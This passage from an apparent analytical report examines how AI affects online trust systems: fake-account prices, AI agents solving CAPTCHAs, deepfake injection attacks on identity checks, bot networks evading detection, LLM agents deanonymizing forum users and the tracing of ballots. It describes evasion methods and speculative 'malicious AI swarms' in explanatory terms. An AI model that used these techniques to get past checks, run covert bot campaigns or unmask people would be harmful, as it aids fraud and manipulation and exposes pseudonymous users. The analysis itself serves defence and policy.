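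WhatsApp and Telegram are harder to cheat from abroad because users can see each other's phone numbers, including the country code. A verification cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with about $0.10 for X and Instagram. The Cambridge team looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

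The team attributes the increase to influence campaigns buying local numbers, which is consistent with prices rising on the two apps where a local number matters most. But sellers might also have had fewer numbers to offer, and prices alone can't show who bought the accounts or whether the accounts affected any votes. The increase was also too small to stop a serious campaign, since 15% on WhatsApp is about 15 cents per account.

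### CAPTCHAs, from paid workers to AI

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures of buses. It measures a few seconds of human attention, which anyone can supply. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that by 2010 attackers could pay workers to solve the puzzles for as little as $1 per thousand.

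Software solvers existed too, but they made little business sense. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that automation was "a big waste of time". They tested a solver that solved 30% of an older set of puzzles and 18% of a newer set, compared with 75% to 90% for people. They estimated that a new solver costing $10,000 to develop would have to solve 20 million puzzles to recover that cost, given that workers charged 50 cents per thousand, and a website could change its puzzle long before then.

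Services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs stayed in business for more than a decade. For *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues posed as workers on two of these services and recorded 425,257 requests in 92 days, aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% targeted Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Prices were still between $1 and $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs, although the puzzles had become more complicated. The study shows that attackers were still paying people to solve large numbers of CAPTCHAs, but its method couldn't count those solved with software.

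AI has since become much better at the puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that people solved 93.3% of a varied set and that every AI agent tested scored far lower. By mid-2026, the best general-purpose model tested in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages, 79% when the pages included distracting material and 62% on harder versions.

Checking how a visitor reached the answer made a bigger difference. For eight kinds of puzzle, Song and colleagues also required the visitor's clicks and drags to be consistent with solving the puzzle. The same model's score on these fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score by any model was 45%. A website may get more protection from watching a visitor's movements than from the puzzle itself, at least until attackers train their software to imitate those movements.

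Smaller models can do well with the right training. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a relatively small model, with nine billion parameters, on 20 kinds of puzzle. Its success rate rose from 11% to 72%, while three commercial general-purpose models scored between 49% and 69% and people scored 94%. Before training, the small model submitted an answer to only about a fifth of the puzzles, so much of what it had to learn was how to finish the task. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reported a wider gap between specialised and general-purpose models, with 84% for one specialised model and 57% and 60% for two general-purpose ones.

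Both specialised models started out as general-purpose models, so they are "narrow" only in that they now do one job. The commercial models in these comparisons are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better. But attackers don't need the newest models. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that small, free models on an ordinary laptop passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions of the most widely used visual CAPTCHA.

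The important change since 2010 may be that CAPTCHA solvers have become more flexible. Websites used to have the advantage because they could change a puzzle cheaply, while attackers had to pay for a new solver. A model that can cope with unfamiliar puzzles takes away much of that advantage. It doesn't save the attacker much money, because human workers would charge only $10 to $40 to solve one CAPTCHA for each of 10,000 accounts. Verifying the same accounts with American phone numbers would cost $2,600.

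### What AI adds once the accounts exist

AI has contributed little to the market for fake accounts. SIM farms supply the phone numbers, low-paid workers were solving CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each by 2010, and simple programs were befriending people on social networks in 2011. The claim that narrow AI removes the protection therefore mostly fails for opening accounts, because cheap labour and basic automation had already removed it. Where accounts are still expensive, as in Japan, the obstacles are SIM cards and identity checks, and a better language model doesn't supply a SIM card or proof of identity. This argument doesn't cover forged identity documents and faces.

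Some attackers need accounts that do very little. A leaderboard vote takes one click, and a seller with bad ratings may only want a new name. Most of what these attackers spend is the price of the account. AI makes more of a difference when an account has to pass for a person in conversation, because that takes constant work.

The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At the average price for X, verifying that many accounts would cost about $114. If each account wrote five replies a day and each reply took a person two minutes, running the network by hand would take 190 hours of work a day, or about 24 full-time employees. At $10 an hour, their wages would be $1,900 a day. A language model can write the replies for far less. The workload is a guess, but the accounts are a one-off expense, while the replies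 have to continue for as long as the campaign does.

Prices from before language models became widespread support the same conclusion. COTSI cites a 2022–23 report in which €10 bought 10,000 fake likes but only 200 fake comments, making a comment 50 times as expensive as a like. The work of writing comments may not explain the whole difference, since platforms might also remove fake comments more often than fake likes. But if AI has made the writing almost free, the price of a comment should have fallen towards that of a like. Repeating the purchases would test this.

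## Deepfake video and remote identity checks

Accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia partly because people have to show photo identification to buy a SIM card. Banks and many government services also ask for identification, and often accept it online. If software could cheaply forge a person's documents and face, it would remove an obstacle that SIM farms and CAPTCHA solvers leave in place.

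### What happens during a remote check

In a remote identity check, an applicant photographs a passport or identity card and then takes a selfie. Software examines the document for signs of forgery, compares its portrait with the selfie, and runs a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive liveness checks, which analyse an image or video the applicant has already taken, from active ones, which ask the applicant to do something, such as blink or move their head. Staff may review doubtful cases, and some services put applicants on a video call with a trained employee.

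The document check is meant to catch invented or altered cards. The face match stops someone from using a stolen card unaltered, and the liveness check stops them from holding up a photo of the card's owner. Photos of strangers are easy to find, but a moving, blinking likeness used to require a mask-maker or a visual-effects team, which was too much trouble for one bank account. Altering a card convincingly also took skill. The document and liveness checks therefore depended on forgery being slow, and many commercial products do both checks poorly.

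In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security tested products for each step of a remote identity check. Face matching did best, with 10 of 16 systems meeting all the minimum requirements, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only two of seven document checkers stopped enough fakes. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes one that rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of false ones. Three of six active liveness checks stopped enough attacks, but only one of 12 passive ones did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

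Stricter checks can also turn away honest people. The active system that stopped every attack in the test rejected about 6% of real applicants. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on three smartphones with 634 paid volunteers. The suppliers had set the systems to reject about 1% of real people. In good office light, with staff helping, seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone. Four did so when volunteers took their own selfies following on-screen instructions, and only one did so in near darkness. One system rejected 66% of the real people who used a particular phone in low light.

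### When the fake never passes in front of the camera

Liveness checks look for glare, a flat surface, a visible edge or similar clues that an attacker is holding a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead inserts forged images or video into the data on its way from the camera to the software that analyses it, so there is no physical object for these checks to detect. Security Magazine notes that checks built for the camera may never run at all.

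*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, warns that every type of remote identity check, including video calls with staff, is vulnerable to injection in some way. A face match offers no protection, because a good deepfake of the document's owner will match the portrait. Liveness checks help a little, because the forged video must look alive and, in an active check, respond on request, but NIST doesn't consider them sufficient. The Homeland Security liveness tests used fakes shown to a camera, so even the system that stopped all of them might fail against injected video.

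An active check is less effective if the attacker's software works live. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were still imperfect, but some could already produce a convincing face in real time.

### Could a reviewer tell?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. According to a summary by the company Ceartas, the 86,155 participants averaged 55% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The summary lists accuracy as 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for still images.

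Suppose 1,000 people apply for an account and 10 of them use deepfakes. A reviewer who judges both real and fake faces correctly 55% of the time would catch five or six of the fakes and wrongly flag about 446 honest applicants. Professional reviewers may do better because they can also consider the document, the address and the device. Training might also help. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's performance, although *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes) describes the results of such efforts as mixed.

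Software detectors do well on the research collections used to develop them, but much worse on fakes from ordinary life. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that circulated in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on academic collections. Without further training, none of them scored above 0.58.

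In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images, with identity checks in mind. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 0.6, and compressing the images, as many websites do automatically, could make the detectors perform much worse.

The problem may lie partly in how researchers set up the detectors. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple open-source method more carefully and raised its accuracy on the 2024 fakes from about 63% to 81%, close to the 82% that the leading commercial detector had scored. But according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% on that collection. Unlike someone judging a clip from social media, an identity service can ask for another recording or examine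 the applicant's device.

### How Arup lost HK$200 million

The best-known deepfake fraud relied on a video call between colleagues rather than a formal identity check. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. The South China Morning Post reports that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts within a week. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with head office. According to Dezeen, Arup told the press that its internal systems were not compromised, so the criminals evidently didn't need to break into them.

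The deepfakes were fairly basic. A police superintendent quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said the criminals had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube. They recorded the meeting in advance, so there was no real conversation, according to China Daily (2024). An unexpected question during the meeting might have exposed the fraud. The false CFO gave instructions and ended the call in a hurry, and the criminals sent further instructions by instant message. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that they also used email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable.

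Published figures for the loss range from $3.2 million to $26 million. The Hong Kong government puts it at about HK$200 million, which is $25.6 million at roughly HK$7.8 to the US dollar. Fortune gives that figure, and Hong Kong Free Press rounded it to $26 million. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as nearly HK$25 million, or $3.2 million, citing a CNN article with "$25 Million" in the headline. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues seem to have mistaken US dollars for Hong Kong dollars and converted them again, so $25.6 million is the figure to use.

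Criminals stole even more from an Italian bank with a text message and a phone call. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group, received a WhatsApp message, seemingly from the group's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller who appeared to be a senior partner at a leading law firm then confirmed the request, according to Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026), which cites Reuters. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that AI had recreated the voice of a well-known lawyer. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers. The bank sent €95 million abroad and recovered more than half, but about €36 million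 is still missing.

Voice cloning was good enough for this kind of fraud before ChatGPT existed. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a case that Forbes reported in October 2021, in which an executive's cloned voice persuaded a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates, who had spoken to the executive before, to approve a $35 million transfer.

Jagtiani and colleagues want banks to delay risky payments until a person has had time to check them. They point to Britain, where cases of criminals tricking people into sending money fell by 20% in 2024 after banks invested in systems that interrupt suspicious payments. This evidence is only suggestive, because the money lost fell by just 2% and other changes may have contributed. But a delay doesn't require anyone to recognise a deepfake. At Arup, a call to head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the fraud.

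### What NIST now requires

The latest revision of NIST's guidelines, published in July 2025, adds controls against injection and forged media. Identity services that follow the guidelines must look for signs that a video didn't come from a real camera, analyse submissions for traces of manipulation, and send them over secure channels. NIST also recommends, but doesn't require, that services authenticate the camera or device. On video calls, staff must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. A pre-recorded meeting like the one at Arup would fail that test, though a good live face swap might pass.

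The guidelines also limit errors. A face match may confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. The liveness check must let through fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts to fool it, and the document check may accept up to 10% of forgeries. If liveness and document failures were independent, a system that only just met these limits would pass about 0.7% of attempts that combined a forged document with a false face. That is good protection against someone with one forged card, but a program that made 10,000 attempts would open about 70 accounts, and it would need about 1.4 million attempts to open 10,000. The liveness limit applies to fakes shown to the camera, so the success rate for injected video could be higher.

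For the service, noticing repeated attempts then matters more than recognising each fake. NIST recommends looking for many applications from one device or in a short time. It also allows services to search their existing accounts for the same face, with at most one false match per 1,000 searches. Staff must review a match before the service turns anyone away. At that rate, a million honest applicants could lead to 1,000 manual reviews. The search would catch an attacker who reused one face, but not one who generated a new face for each application.

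### Dozens of accounts so far

The cases the authorities have made public are much smaller than that. The Hong Kong government has described a syndicate that used deepfake technology to replace the portraits on lost identity cards, passed online banks' face checks and opened 19 accounts. The case involved about HK$220,000 ($28,000), and police arrested 23 people. If the new portraits showed members of the syndicate, the face match and the liveness check may have worked correctly, and only the document check failed.

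Dutch prosecutors say a man opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO with stolen identity documents and doctored images of his own face. Some of the documents came from people who had answered an advert for a flat, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The bank became suspicious because one application combined a woman's identity document with a man's face, and its investigation uncovered the other accounts. The leaderboard cost formula left out this kind of linked detection. iProov (2026) reports that the man denied knowing about the deepfakes, and that in March 2026 the court ordered further investigation instead of giving a verdict.

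Official totals are also low. Hong Kong police received three fraud cases involving deepfakes from January to November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government. They recorded none among the 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, according to figures given to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). In the United States, the FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, as HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion total in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of them, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI's count covers every use of AI, including fake social media profiles.

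The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, since victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. Counts of false identities are even less reliable, because police records don't include accounts that pass every check and never arouse suspicion. There could be thousands of undetected accounts despite the low totals, but there is no good public evidence of them.

Face-swapping and voice-cloning models are narrow in the strictest sense, because developers train them for a single task. People did much of the remaining work in these cases. At Arup and Fideuram, the fraudsters chose a victim, worked out whose instructions that person would obey, and arranged accounts to receive the money. Such attacks can be very profitable without being scalable in Herley's sense. iProov reports that police found chats in which the Dutch suspect asked ChatGPT how to get past the bank's security, so a general-purpose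 model may have helped him. But someone still had to collect the identity documents, and security cameras filmed the suspect depositing large amounts of cash in the accounts himself.

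## Bot detection and the recognition of people from their behaviour

The Dutch bank uncovered all 46 accounts by following up one odd application. Websites routinely look for odd details and hidden connections between accounts, because a fake account that passes every sign-up check may still be exposed by its later activity. Behaviour recognition means classifying or identifying people, bots or AI models from patterns in how they write, move, click or vote. Sites use it to find fake accounts, and the leaderboard attackers used it to tell which model had written an answer. Other people can use it to work out who wrote an anonymous post or marked a secret ballot.

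### What gives a bot away

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) divides detection into account, content and campaign levels. At the account level, a site can look at an account's age, profile and habits. A crude bot posts at all hours or repeats the same sequence of actions, while a person is more erratic. On a computer, a person's pointer tends to curve and slow down before a click, whereas a crude script jumps straight to the button. Checks of this kind worked well in the CAPTCHA tests by Song and colleagues. But a bot that posts through a programming interface instead of a web page leaves no pointer movements to check.

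Bot detection based on content traditionally looked for copied posts and bad grammar. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes these signs as obsolete now that language models write the posts. One newer method looks for sudden changes in an account's style, which may mean its owner has sold it or handed it over to a program.

At the campaign level, a site compares accounts with each other. Someone who runs a thousand accounts is most vulnerable to this comparison, because one program with one purpose usually controls them all.

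Suppose 1,000 independent accounts each have a 5% chance of posting in a given five-minute period. On average 50 will post, and the number will usually be between 36 and 64. The chance that 100 or more will post is about one in 12 billion.

Real people don't act fully independently, though. A goal or an earthquake can easily prompt 100 of them to post at once, so a single burst of posts proves little. It is much more suspicious if the same accounts repeatedly post together. If 100 accounts all posted in one five-minute period on Monday, and each independently had a 5% chance of posting in a particular period on Thursday, the chance that all 100 would post in that period is 0.05 to the power of 100, or about one in 10^130. Even if a shared interest raised each account's chance to 50%, the chance that all 100 would post would be about one in 10^30. The site can conclude that something connects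 the accounts without knowing who runs them or whether their posts are true. The connection may be innocent, such as a fan club or a protest.

### When software varies the words and the timing

An operator can easily remove much of this evidence. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how easily this can be done on Telegram, where channels broadcast posts to subscribers. They added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels each to real posts from up to 195 channels, so they knew which channels were fake. Many of the real channels covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel as cover, and usually four more that pushed a fictional claim.

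The table shows the AUC of three common detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector looks for | Careless campaign | Campaign that avoids the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53, when each channel rewords the message |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54, when posts are up to six hours apart |
| The same link | 1.00 | about 0.5, when posts have no link |

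A random number generator is enough to spread out the posts. Rewording them requires a language model, though Olejnik's experiments suggest that a small one would do.

A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It converted each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings, even in different languages. Its AUC was 1.00 against every campaign that promoted its claim four times a day on each channel, including campaigns where half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. An operator can change the wording and timing of posts, but the accounts still have to promote the same claim.

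Posting less often hid the campaign better. When each channel pushed a vague claim only once a day, the AUC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the writing style. But on average, no more than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the harder of these two cases, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are rough. The differences are probably because some channels constantly relay the same sources, which makes them look coordinated. A platform that tried hard to catch quiet campaigns could therefore punish some political communities much more than others.

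An operator who disguises bots by having each one post a quarter as often needs four times as many accounts to publish the same amount. On X, where verifying an account by phone costs about ten cents, going from 1,000 accounts to 4,000 would add about $300.

Detection may also get harder as ordinary users write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote for every channel, and the AUC of the meaning-based detector fell to about 0.6. Part of the drop occurred because the simulated fake channels published more cover posts. But the simulated "real" channels were also about 40 times more alike than the actual ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. Channels on real platforms might also become somewhat more alike, although their users have more varied interests than copies of one model.

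### The botnet that posted its own refusals

The operator of the best-studied AI botnet made a much simpler mistake. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write what the operator wanted, and the software posted the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for a stock phrase from these refusals and found 9,112 accounts that had posted or shared it. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But several of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, and Yang and Menczer used those links to find a network of 1,140 accounts, which they called "fox8" after one of the sites. The earlier estimate of how much labour automated conversation saves comes from this network.

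The fox8 accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Botometer, a detector that uses more than 1,000 features of an account, recognised almost none of the individual accounts as bots, but they were conspicuous as a group. Each account followed about 13 of the others, with much less variation than in a natural network. Pairs of fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as pairs in a comparison group of accounts that had posted the same stock phrase. The three websites shared an internet address, and all three were registered within two days.

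Yang and Menczer also tested software designed to detect AI-written text. They averaged one detector's scores over each account's posts and chose the cut-off that best separated the bots from an equal number of human accounts. The cut-off worked fairly well on those same accounts, but it flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms came from accounts with just one or two very short posts, such as "thank you".

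The fox8 software apparently used simple rules to decide when to post and whom to follow, and needed ChatGPT only for the writing. This got the bots past checks on individual accounts, but it doesn't show that they influenced anyone. The average account had only 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 bots. A more careful operator would have filtered out ChatGPT's refusals, so better-run networks may have gone unnoticed.

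### What the *Science* paper documents and what it forecasts

In January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned in *Science* of a more capable kind of network. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The fox8 network coordinated its accounts, but there is no sign that it adapted or planned by itself.

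The paper documents more modest events. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign to illustrate the limits of human-run operations. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, but more posts wouldn't necessarily have been more persuasive.

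The harms from swarms are forecasts. One operator might run thousands of personas, test millions of versions of a message and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. Swarms might also drive politicians and journalists out of public life with harassment that looks spontaneous. Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and say that public scepticism and a move to smaller online communities could limit them.

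Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, who co-wrote the paper, were more confident in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, a piece for general readers. They describe swarms as "now emerging" and cite a Russia-linked bot farm with 968 X accounts, which the US Justice Department said it had disrupted in 2024. That case shows that AI-assisted fake accounts exist, but not that they can coordinate or adapt without a human operator. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), AI agents have reproduced the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control, so swarms may well be technically possible. Yet the October paper on Africa, which has the same lead author, still found no clear evidence of autonomous swarms at scale. Schroeder and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign there that needed AI only for writing,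 and that published more articles after adopting it with no detectable loss of credibility.

### How many AI accounts there are, and whether sites can find them

There seems to be no reliable public count of covert AI-run accounts, and the available figures measure other things. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, claimed over 1.5 million registered agents within weeks. But most of those agents are openly AI. Marcus and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five accounts or posts in online discussions of major events was automated, which includes bots that don't use AI. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement on seven platforms in 2025 for its report *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). According to an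 item in Small Wars Journal, the centre received more than 100,000 interactions from over 30,000 fake accounts, with limited detection. The item also reports that AI-enabled bots now blend into real conversations, but the totals don't show how many of the accounts used AI.

Finding such accounts may be easier than recognising a single AI-written post, because a site can examine everything an account has written. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people tell AI text from human text with only 50% to 52% accuracy. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, and trained detectors on the results. They then tested the detectors on a dataset of fox8 bots and human accounts. On single posts, the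 best AUC was only 0.72. Averaging each account's scores raised it to 0.989, and 20 posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97. Averaging helps because chance variation between posts tends to cancel out, which makes a slight tendency present in every post easier to detect.

This method works only on accounts that write, so it cannot detect accounts that just vote or click "like". An operator can also replace an account after a handful of posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the fox8 bots predate current models and were unusually easy to find. In their own tests, text was harder to detect when it came from the larger of the two models or from models that had seen examples of the user's earlier conversations. The fox8 result may also overstate the method's accuracy because the human posts in the dataset are years older than the bots' posts and may differ from them in subject.

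*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* criticises bot-detection research more broadly, arguing that tests often compare bots with randomly chosen users when they should include people who post as often as the bots but don't coordinate with anyone. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) predicts that evidence from the text of posts will become less useful as AI bots spread. It recommends that sites keep using this evidence but make sure their behavioural checks work well without it.

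Bot detection also depends on whether platforms want to find fake accounts. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) argues that social media companies have relaxed or eliminated moderation and pay people for engaging posts whether or not the content is real.

### Recognising people by their pencil marks

Identification is useful to attackers too. A pseudonym protects its owner partly because finding the real name can take hours of detective work, and few people are worth the trouble. Similarly, if a patient person could recognise a voter from the marks on a paper ballot without a name, the voter's anonymity depends partly on the effort required.

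In *Bubble Trouble* (2011), Calandrino, Clarkson and Felten tested whether software could recognise people from the way they fill in the small circles, or "bubbles", on a form. They used surveys that 92 high-school students had filled in with pencil. For each student, the software learned from 12 bubbles and then had to recognise the student from eight others. The software recorded 804 numbers for each bubble, for details such as its outline and how dark each part was, and a standard classifier compared them.

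The software's first guess was right 51.1% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The right student was among its top three guesses 75.0% of the time and among its top ten 92.4%. At an eighth of the original image resolution, the first guess was still right 45.1% of the time. Reducing the number of bubbles lowered accuracy much more, to 5.3% with one bubble to learn from and one to recognise.

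The same method can check whether the right person filled in a form. At one setting, it accepted 7.8% of impostors and rejected 9.9% of genuine students. Calandrino and colleagues suggest that election officials could use it to look for stuffed ballot boxes, where many ballots might have suspiciously similar marks.

This method could also threaten ballot secrecy. Humboldt County in California has published scans of its ballots at a high enough resolution for it to work. An employer could compare them with the bubbles on a job application. A New Jersey voting district has fewer than 750 registered voters, so a 50% turnout would leave fewer than 375 ballots to search. Even without identifying the right ballot, the employer could make a good guess at the applicant's vote if the software narrowed the search to ten ballots and all ten favoured the same candidate.

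But the experiment differed greatly from a real election. Each student filled in all the bubbles on the same survey, and Calandrino and colleagues didn't know whether people's marks stay the same over time. A different pen or form could make a voter much harder to recognise, and 375 ballots are about four times as many as the 92 surveys in the test.

### Linking a pseudonym to a name

Older methods of linking pseudonyms to people needed either structured data, such as film ratings, or a skilled investigator. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models in place of the investigator. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they asked an AI agent with web search to work out who each user was. It named 226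 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others.

Each attempt by the agent to identify a profile's owner cost between $1 and $4. If an investigator took five hours per profile at $30 an hour, identifying the owners of 10,000 profiles would cost $1.5 million. The agent would cost $40,000 at $4 per attempt. Lermen and colleagues say that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is the cost. The expense of investigation therefore protected most pseudonyms, whether or not their owners realised it.

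In a larger test, they searched for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models summarised each person's job, education and other details, and a search program found the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Other models then picked the best match and estimated how likely it was to be right. When they accepted only matches likely enough to keep 99% of the accepted matches correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%.

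The results were weaker when people revealed less. Lermen and colleagues divided the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and more specialised ones, then tried to match each user's two sets of posts. When 99% of its answers were correct, the system matched 2.8% of users. When 90% were correct, it matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

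The Hacker News figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide, because those users had chosen to publish their names. The main tests also searched only for people who had an account to find. If most targets don't have one, more of the matches will be false unless the attacker accepts fewer of them. Lermen and colleagues estimated that, even if only one target in 10,000 had a matching account, a simpler version of the system on Reddit would find about 9% of those accounts, with 90% of its answers correct.

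The full system relied heavily on general-purpose models to find the Hacker News accounts. Its search program alone found only 4.4% of the accounts at the strictest setting, about a tenth of what the full system found. The evidence for narrow automation is therefore stronger for pencil marks, where a simple classifier from 2011 was enough, though neither method needed an AI with goals of its own.

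Sites might use account matching to detect when one person runs many accounts, but it could also expose whistleblowers and others with good reasons to keep their accounts separate. It might also work poorly on bots, because an operator can have a language model invent a different life story for each one.

### Why vote buyers need to trace ballots

A secret ballot makes buying votes unreliable. A buyer who pays $100 can't check how the seller votes, so the seller can take the money and vote for someone else. Threats are hard to enforce for the same reason.

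Tracing doesn't have to be very accurate to change this. Suppose a buyer promises a voter $100 if the ballot the software picks as theirs shows a vote for the buyer's candidate. The software picks the right ballot 51% of the time, and otherwise picks one that has a 50% chance of favouring that candidate. A voter who obeys will be paid 75.5% of the time, and one who disobeys 24.5%, so obeying is worth an extra $51 on average. If the software guessed at random, obeying would be worth almost nothing. Coercion may require even less accuracy, because workers who merely believe their boss can trace ballots already have a reason to obey.

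Vote buyers could trace some ballots without any AI. In "pattern voting", the buyer tells a voter to choose an unusual combination of candidates in the less important contests, then looks for a ballot with that combination. Ten contests with two candidates each allow 1,024 combinations, which is often enough to single out one ballot among 375. Software that recognises voters by how they mark their ballots could also expose people who hadn't agreed to anything. One proposed remedy for pattern voting is to cut each ballot into separate contests, but software might defeat this by matching the marks on the pieces.

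A buyer needs the ballots, or good scans of them, and a sample of each voter's marks. Officials can keep the scans private. Calandrino and colleagues point out that a list of the choices on each ballot is enough for an audit, although it would still allow pattern voting. Some voters in Los Angeles County have used a device that stamps a circle of ink, so their marks vary much less from person to person. These measures would still work however easy it became to analyse the marks. The buyer also has to find willing sellers. Buying 5,000 votes means making an illegal offer to at least 5,000 people, any of whom could go to the police, and software that finds their ballots doesn't reduce that risk.

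## Elections: which steps automation can reach

Someone who wants to change an election result without buying votes can cast ballots in other people's names, stop real voters from voting, or alter ballots after people have cast them. Each of these makes the count wrong. A voter persuaded by a lie still casts a genuine ballot, and the count records it correctly, however harmful the lie is. Whether automation can break an election as a trust system therefore depends mainly on whether software can fake, block or alter votes. Deepfakes matter here when they keep people away from the polls or make an accurate count look false.

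### From the register to the audit

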